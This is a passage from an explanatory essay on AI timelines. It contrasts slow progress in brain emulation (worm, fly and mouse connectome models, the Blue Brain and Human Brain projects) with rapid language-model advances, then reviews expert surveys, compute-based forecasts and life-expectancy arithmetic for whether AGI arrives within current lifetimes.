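| 0.6 | 0.6 | A and B are both active |
| 1 | 1 | A or B is active |
| 1 | −1 | A is active and B is not |

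The wiring map is identical in all three cases. To tell them apart, researchers need to know how strong each connection is, whether it excites or inhibits the next cell, and what properties each neuron has, such as its threshold. Real worm neurons are more complicated than this example because most of them vary their signals smoothly instead of firing.

Electron microscopes show the connections between neurons in fine detail, but only in dead, sliced tissue. For decades, the main way to measure a living neuron's electrical properties was to place an electrode on it by hand, and researchers could manage only about three neurons at once. They can now watch many neurons together by making them glow when active. But when Zanichelli and colleagues wrote their report, nobody had recorded more than 90 per cent of a worm's neurons at once.

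Neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they have no connection with. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues activated worm neurons one at a time with light and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often didn't travel as the wiring map predicted, partly because of these chemicals. Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included neuropeptides, the best-studied group of these chemicals.

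A simulation based on a fixed map can't learn, because learning alters the strengths of connections and the properties of neurons. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in as many as 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections, and White's map combined parts of five animals. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009), which filled gaps in that map, says that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient. Allen and Greaves likewise said in 2011 that duplicating a brain would require knowing how each part behaves.

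### The fruit fly

In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published the full connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million connections, according to Science News' *Scientists have traced all 54.5 million connections in a fruit fly’s brain*. Software traced the neurons through images of thin slices, and people corrected its mistakes. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, puts the time spent correcting the first version at 33 person-years.

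Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simple model of the whole brain. Each neuron behaves like a leaky bucket of water. Excitatory signals raise the level, inhibitory signals lower it, and some water constantly leaks away. When the level reaches a certain mark, the neuron fires and the bucket empties. Every neuron has the same mark and leaks at the same rate. The strength of a connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant. The researchers set this constant by trial and error and used the same value for the whole brain. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted activity in the neurons that extend the fly's feeding tube.

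Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system as a neural network. They took the connections from earlier, partial maps and trained the unknown values so that the network could detect motion. Its units then responded much like real neurons that other researchers had recorded in dozens of experiments. So researchers can learn a good deal about some circuits from a wiring map, at least in flies, whose wiring varies little between individuals.

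Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, made the boldest claim. On 8 March 2026 its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced that the company had "uploaded a fruit fly". A video showed a virtual fly walking, grooming itself and eating, next to a picture of its brain activity. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Andregg (2026) claimed "91% behavior accuracy" and called the result a real uploaded animal, though he said the fly could not form long-term memories.

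Two days later, the company published a much more careful account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which does not mention the 91 per cent. Eon's engineers had connected Shiu's model to a virtual body that other researchers had built. The combined system repeats four steps:

1. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons.
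2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds.
3. The system reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. The body carries out the instructions, which changes what the fly senses.

The body comes with controllers already trained to walk like a fly, so the brain model never computes how to move a leg. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons carrying commands down from the brain, but Eon used only a few and set by hand how strongly each would affect the body. Eon also admitted that the activity in the visual system was "somewhat 'decorative'", because it had little effect on what the simulated fly did.

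Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script could have produced nearly the same video by making the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk. Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, largely conceded the point in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, saying the simulation was "not a full blown copy of a fly".

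*The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the researchers began building in December 2025 and released in response to Eon's announcement. They attached a simulated connectome of a worm, which has no legs, to a virtual fly, and routed signals from the fly's body to the worm's sensory neurons at random. Then they trained a separate neural network to turn the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements, rewarding it for matching recordings of real flies. The virtual fly walked very realistically.

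Brunton and colleagues thought that a randomly connected network would have done just as well, but a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* criticized them for not testing one. Another reviewer noted that the worm's neurons can produce rhythms, which walking requires, so its connectome may have contributed something. Still, the experiment shows that realistic movement is not enough to prove that a brain model works like a brain.

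A better map followed in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the complete nervous system of a male fly, with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections. The map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which Eon's model lacked. Within days people had posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault examined those whose code he could find and concluded that most did not show a full loop from sensing to movement. The maker of one, in which a fly plays the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, said the fly had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

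### A cubic millimetre of mouse brain

In 1979 Francis Crick wrote that it was no use asking for the impossible, such as the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published most of such a wiring diagram. Its researchers recorded the activity of tens of thousands of neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos, then sliced and mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue. The map contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. People have so far checked only a small fraction of the neurons by hand.

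That is about 0.2 per cent of a mouse's brain. Another team has mapped a similar volume of human cortex, which is less than a millionth of a human brain. By the time of the 2025 report, the team had fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in that sample.

MICrONS began in 2016 as a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research arm, which hoped to improve machine learning by working out the brain's algorithms. If the brain-first argument were right, AI would have had to wait for a project like this. By the time the project's map appeared, language models had already passed the Turing test without it. The project's scientists used AI to trace the neurons and to predict how they would respond to new images.

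### Markram's ten years

At a conference in Oxford in July 2009, the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that it was not impossible to build a human brain and that "we can do it in 10 years". He had founded the Blue Brain Project at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne in 2005. He and his colleagues measured a sample of neurons from young rats, sorted them into types, and used statistical rules to fill in the rest on a supercomputer, without mapping every connection.

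In 2015 the Blue Brain Project published a simulation of about a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex, with 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses. A human brain has nearly three million times as many neurons. The project, which the Swiss government paid roughly 20 million francs a year for much of its life, closed at the end of 2024.

Markram's European venture, the Human Brain Project, was much larger. In January 2013 the European Commission chose it as one of two flagship research programmes, each with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. Many neuroscientists already considered its goal unrealistic. In July 2014, after its leaders dropped a division studying cognition from their core plans, more than 150 scientists signed an open letter to the Commission. They objected to the project's narrow approach and its management, asked for an independent review, and threatened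 to boycott the project. More than 800 people eventually signed.

In 2015, a mediation committee agreed with much of the criticism, and the project replaced its three-man executive committee, which included Markram. It then concentrated on tools for other scientists, including a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform and computers modelled on networks of neurons. Some of its researchers developed personalised brain models to help surgeons plan epilepsy operations. The project ended in September 2023 without having simulated a human brain. It had spent about €607 million, of which the European Union provided €406 million.

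A reviewer of *The digital sphinx* calls Blue Brain a failure and a warning that more biological detail does not necessarily bring understanding. Scientists have to decide which details to measure, but nobody yet knows which ones matter.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether better data would solve the problem. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied common neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had reconstructed all its connections from photographs and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording therefore had a perfect connectome, could record every part at once, and could check their results against the chip's known design. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as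 the chip's behaviours.

| Method | What they did to the chip | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Studying damage | Disabled one transistor at a time | Some transistors were essential to only one of the games |
| Matching activity to a stimulus | Compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of a point on the screen | Some transistors seemed to respond to particular levels of brightness |
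| Measuring brain rhythms | Averaged the activity across whole regions | The regions had rhythms resembling those of brains |

From the first result, a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that the chip has a *Donkey Kong* transistor. Each transistor does a small part of some general operation, such as adding two numbers, that only one game happened to need. An engineer would explain that transistors form logic gates, which form units that add and store numbers. Jonas and Kording's analyses picked out a few real features, such as the chip's clock signal, but did not reveal this organisation.

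One objection is that a method could fail on the chip and still work on a brain, because the two are built differently. The 6502 has a single clock and few spare parts, so one fault can stop it, whereas brains usually tolerate the loss of a neuron. Jonas and Kording acknowledged many of these differences. Grace Lindsay argued in 2022 that artificial neural networks would be a fairer test of the methods, since they are more like brains and researchers can still inspect every part.

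Another reply is that good neuroscientists do more than collect data and hope for an explanation. John Krakauer and colleagues argued in 2017 that researchers should first analyse behaviour carefully and form theories about how an animal produces it. Someone who suspected that the chip added numbers, for example, could design an experiment to check. Their advice is sound, but it largely supports Jonas and Kording, who were warning against relying on data alone.

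Kording later suggested that people may be looking for the wrong kind of explanation. He and Timothy Lillicrap pointed out in 2019 that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Yet nobody can summarise what the network's millions of trained connections do. A brain's learning rules may likewise be much easier to describe than the brain they produce. If so, even a complete account of an adult brain's wiring could be the wrong place to look for principles engineers could use.

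### What language models did in the meantime

Peter Kassan, a computer scientist, used the worm as evidence against AI in a mid-2000s essay for *Skeptic* magazine. He wrote that thousands of scientists had studied its roughly 300 neurons, yet nobody had a computer model of them, and the human cortex had 100 million times as many. He also thought a program would need a store of knowledge about committees and marches to work out who "they" were in Winograd's original pair of sentences, in which a committee refuses a group a parade permit. Two decades later, nobody has fully simulated the worm, but language models handle Winograd's sentences easily.

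| Year | The worm | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Researchers publish corrected wiring maps of both sexes | GPT-2 writes paragraphs that often stay on topic |
| 2020 | Dalrymple's deadline passes | GPT-3 translates and does simple sums after seeing a few examples |
| 2023 | Randi and colleagues measure how signals travel between neurons | GPT-4 passes a simulated bar examination |
| 2024 | BAAIWorm simulates 136 neurons | o1 outscores people with doctorates on a set of hard science questions |
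| 2025 | A full simulation is still an open problem | Models reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
| 2026 | OpenWorm is still aiming for realistic crawling | Claude and Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis |

The strong version of the brain-first argument is false for the abilities in the right-hand column. Developers built machines with these abilities when biologists could not yet explain all the behaviour of a worm, let alone a person. A sceptic can answer that none of these abilities amounts to intelligence, but must then give a reason that passes the test for a legitimate change of criterion.

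Biologists understand some of the worm's circuits well, including those that make it back away from a touch, so their inability to simulate the whole animal is an imperfect measure of what they know. Brain emulation has also had far fewer resources than AI. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it, and Nvidia's investment in OpenAI in February 2026 was about forty times what the Human Brain Project spent in ten years. With more money, scientists might have simulated the whole worm long ago. That possibility matters for forecasts of brain science, but it doesn't support the claim that AI had to wait for brain science.

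The middle version of the argument could still be true despite these dates, because machines might need some principle from biology to gain abilities they lack, such as learning a job over many years. The dates also don't show whether a machine could be conscious. They do give some support to the argument's other premise, that biology will progress slowly.

### The prospects of emulating a human brain

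Copying a particular person's brain does require brain science to come first. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post by the neurologist Steven Novella, discusses Ray Kurzweil's forecast that people would reverse-engineer the brain's basic functions by 2030. Novella expected eventual success but refused to guess when. He noted that "basic functions" was vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at any point. He also rejected Kurzweil's argument that the small size of the genome limits the brain's complexity, because a brain needs input from the world to develop. For example, vision with two eyes develops properly only if both eyes can see.

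The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 in today's money, for the first worm connectome, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain with 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion to map and a human brain $8.6 trillion. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron, which would take about another seventy years at the average rate of decline since 1986. Better AI for tracing neurons could shorten that time considerably. The images of one human brain would fill more than two billion one-terabyte drives.

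A map would still not show how the neurons behave. Current methods for watching neurons with light reach less than a millimetre into tissue, so scientists can't record every neuron in a large brain. Both Asterisk and Zanichelli and colleagues therefore recommend starting with worms, flies and young fish, where researchers can measure structure and activity together and learn to predict one from the other. If those predictions also work for mammals, a map of a larger brain might be enough. Eon, however, plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

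Januszewski and Jain, who work on brain mapping at Google, wrote in September that modelling the human brain "remains out of reach". In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect AI to drive much of the further progress by tracing neurons, simulating circuits and predicting their activity. They also suggest that AI will help redefine what it means to understand a brain.

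## What experts forecast, and how long a lifetime is

Neither the goalpost argument nor the brain-first argument implies a date by itself. People who offer dates rely on their own judgement, on surveys of researchers or on trends in computing power. Sceptics can fairly reply that some of the field's founders also offered dates and were wrong by decades.

### Simon, Minsky and the missed dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon forecast that machines would do all human work within twenty years, or by 1985. In 1967 Marvin Minsky of MIT wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation". If a generation is thirty years, that meant by 1997, when Deep Blue could win at chess but do nothing else. Life magazine quoted Minsky in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said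 the magazine had misquoted him.

Simon and Minsky knew as much about AI as anyone alive, so their failed forecasts are a good reason to discount confident dates from the people building the machines, but a much weaker reason to think that AI will never come. Simon also gave computers ten years to win the chess championship, and they took forty. If his forecast about work is off by the same factor of four, it will come true in 2045. One case can't establish a correction factor, though. Pessimists have also been badly wrong, as Piet Hut was about Go.

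The two forecasts were also atypical of the field. In 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human-level intelligence. Nearly all thought it would take at least twenty years, and many chose fifty years or more.

### Do forecasters pick dates just before their own deaths?

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. More than a third predicted that it would arrive 15 to 25 years later. Experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and recent predictions resembled older ones that had already failed. A date twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is soon enough to interest people but far enough off that few will remember to check.

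Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law" proposed by the writer Kevin Kelly, which holds that people expect a technology that could save them from death to arrive just in time to do so. If this were true of AI, a 30-year-old forecaster should predict that it will arrive in about fifty years, and a 60-year-old in about twenty. Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted dates with the forecasters' remaining life expectancies and found no such pattern. Wishful thinking about death therefore doesn't seem to explain why the predictions were unreliable.

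Published predictions come disproportionately from people with something striking to say. Surveys reduce this problem by asking everyone in a defined group the same question.

### What thousands of researchers said

In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups when there would be a machine able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* gives a median date of 2040 for a 50 per cent chance, but a mean of 2081, because respondents could choose any year up to 5000 and a few very late answers pulled the mean up.

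AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys. For the 2023 round, its researchers wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They described the subject only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with particular worries, and they paid respondents. About 15 per cent replied, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates.

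*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 results. One question was when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and another was when they could do the same for every *job*. The table gives the years by which respondents as a group saw a 50 per cent chance of each. The 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round.

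| Year of survey | Respondents | Every task | Every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

In these surveys, the forecast wait for machines that can do every task fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38, then 24, then 18. The largest drop came between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Before that, some researchers had pushed their forecasts back. *Forecasting AI Progress* reports that when other researchers went back in 2019 to people who had answered in 2016, the group's date for a 50 per cent chance had moved from 2062 to 2076.

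Respondents also forecast narrower tasks, and they have been too pessimistic about some and too optimistic about others. In 2023 they gave all but six of 39 tasks at least a 50 per cent chance of being feasible within ten years. One of the six was solving a famous problem such as those on the Millennium Prize list, which includes the Riemann hypothesis, but AI helped to solve such a problem within about three years. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, respondents had since moved 15 to later dates.

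The 2024 answers were nearly two years old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. They probably also under-represent staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds its respondents. This under-representation could make the forecast dates later. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical about explosive growth than company researchers. Company researchers see the newest systems first, but they also have more to gain from believing in them.

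### How the wording changes the answer

In every round, respondents' date for machines being able to do all jobs was more than fifty years later than their date for all tasks. This makes little sense, because jobs consist of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, they can do everything a surgeon does by then. Grace and colleagues don't know why the dates differ. One possible reason is that respondents had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated before they answered about all jobs, and that single example may have pushed their dates back.

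Both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), is therefore wrong to say that the question about jobs also requires machines to be in economic use, which would account for some of the gap.

An even smaller change of wording had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents for the year by which an event would have a given probability, such as 50 per cent, and the other half for its probability within a given number of years, such as 20. Anyone with a settled opinion should give matching answers to both. In 2023, respondents asked the first way put a 50 per cent chance of machines doing every task 17 years away, in 2040, while those asked the second way put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines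 the two.

Most researchers evidently have no settled date in mind and work one out when asked. Their answers are still evidence that a large, well-informed group thinks human-level AI is quite likely this century, but planning around the exact years they give would be foolish.

### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, along with "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI with unusual precision, as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

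In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happened, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 per cent by 2050 and 75 per cent by 2065. The institute's headline date of 2050 applies only if the panel agrees before 2100. Including the 20 per cent chance that it doesn't moves the 50 per cent date to the late 2050s.

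Because the panel has to *agree* that AGI exists, these are partly forecasts of what experts will be willing to call AGI. If the AI effect is strong among them, they will agree only some time after the machine exists. The panel's date is also later than 2042, the date the 2024 survey gave for AI that can do every task, although the panel's definition leaves out physical work and so should be easier to meet.

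The experts also forecast near-term progress. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the longest software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the time the tasks take humans. The median expert expected the best model to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026. METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

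In a smaller poll in October 2026, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had written papers on AI. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 per cent thought AGI already existed, another 44 per cent expected it within five years, and only 4 per cent thought nobody could ever build it. But 52 per cent thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. That fits the middle version of the brain-first argument, although the published results don't show that anyone expected the breakthrough to come from biology.

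### Using the brain as a measure of computing power

Some forecasters base their predictions on the brain without claiming to understand it. They estimate how much calculation it does and ask when computers will be able to do as much.

Hans Moravec, the roboticist behind Moravec's paradox, based his estimate of the brain's computing power on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because engineers had written programs that did similar work. In the late 1990s he estimated that matching a retina would take about a billion computer instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 100 trillion (10¹⁴). He expected cheap machines to reach that speed in the 2020s, and he was right, since the fastest graphics cards for video games now do about 10¹⁴ calculations a second. But speed alone does not make a computer intelligent, so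 the hardware forecast was not enough to predict when AI would arrive.

Joe Carlsmith made a more thorough estimate in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. One of his methods was to count signals. A brain has at least 10¹⁴ synapses. If each passes on about one signal a second, and a computer needs about ten calculations to reproduce the effect of a signal, the total is 10¹⁵ calculations a second. Carlsmith thought this was more likely than not to be enough, but the plausible values for each step gave him a range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

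Also in 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at the same foundation, used such figures to forecast *transformative AI*. Her method had three steps.

1. Estimate how much calculation it would take to train a transformative system, using several comparisons with biology.
2. Estimate how quickly computing would get cheaper, training methods would improve and companies would spend more.
3. Find the year in which somebody could afford the training.

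The first step is by far the most uncertain. A brain that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, does 10²⁴ calculations. That might be enough if training a machine is like raising a person. If it is more like repeating evolution, the relevant total is all the calculations done by the nervous systems of our ancestors, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹, or 100 million billion times as many. Cotra gave both extremes little weight and relied mostly on estimates in between, based on how much training a neural network of roughly the brain's power would need. Her median date was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040.

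Eliezer Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in a 2021 essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and a computer program use calculation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. He pointed out that a brain runs on 20 watts, but nobody would forecast that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also argued that better methods would keep reducing the calculation required, in ways no biologist could measure.

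The enormous range in Cotra's first step shows that he had a point. By outside estimates, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations to train GPT-4, some twenty times the figure for a human lifetime, and GPT-4 did not transform the world. Much more capable models have followed, although nobody has come near the figure for evolution. Biology therefore gave a very loose lower limit and an upper limit that now looks irrelevant. But Cotra was right to expect more computing power to keep producing more capable systems, and her method did not require anyone to explain the brain first.

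Later forecasters have kept her second and third steps and replaced the first. The AI Futures Project (2026), a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses METR's measurements of models to estimate the computing needed to automate programming. This is an improvement because it relies on what machines have done instead of a guess about synapses.

The forecasts have not been stable. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), published in December, put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the group's previous model had. By the spring, Kokotajlo had moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November the group's forecasters concluded that an AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all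 white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

They changed their minds mainly because of a METR report released on 5 November. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed the most important evidence from the published version, so outsiders can't check the conclusion. Cotra, who now works at METR, said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, but she called for far more and better evidence.

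Other close observers expect slower progress. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of an automated AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's tasks are neater than real work because a computer has to be able to mark them. OpenAI's records of its staff's use of AI show that the length of task models can reliably complete is growing much more slowly than these forecasts imply. This is a serious objection to the 2027 date, but a delay of five or ten years would do little to support the view that AI is a century away.

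### Three lifetimes

In recent American life tables, a person of 70 has about 16 years left on average, a person of 40 about 41 and a person of 20 about 59. Counting from the end of 2026, those lifetimes end in about 2042, 2067 and 2085. The tables assume that death rates stay as they are, so these estimates will be too low if medicine improves.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 per cent. Multiplying that by the panel's chances for particular years gives 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. The simplest way to estimate the chance for years in between is to assume it rises steadily. It rises from 60 to 80 per cent over the 35 years from 2065 to 2100, so by 2067, the 40-year-old's date, it is about 61 per cent.

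The table also uses a stricter standard, the 2023 survey's question about every job, including physical ones such as surgery. Respondents gave a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and a 50 per cent chance by 2116.

| Age now | Average lifetime ends | AGI, by the panel's definition | Machines able to do every job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2042 | 25% | 13% |
| 40 | 2067 | 61% | 25% |
| 20 | 2085 | 71% | 34% |

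Allowing for differences in when people die changes these figures by only a few percentage points, far less than the choice of question does. If we use the 2023 survey's date for when AI will be able to do every task, the 70-year-old's chance rises to about 40 per cent, and the other two have a better than even chance. If the AI Futures Project is right, most 70-year-olds will live to see AI that can automate office work.

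Such a machine may also exist for years before it is widely used. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50 per cent chance that AI will be able to do 90 per cent of knowledge jobs by 2034, but only a 50 per cent chance that it will be doing half of them within ten years of that. On those figures, a 70-year-old might well live to see AI become able to do most knowledge jobs, but not to see it doing half of them.

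The panel's median expert therefore gives odds of three to one that a 70-year-old who says "not in my lifetime" is right. The same expert would not agree with a 20-year-old who says it, unless the 20-year-old means machines that can do every job. The sceptics' claim is stronger than either, because it covers everyone now alive. Some babies born in 2026 will probably live past 2130, and even the respondents who were asked about every job gave machines a 50 per cent chance of being able to do them all by 2116.
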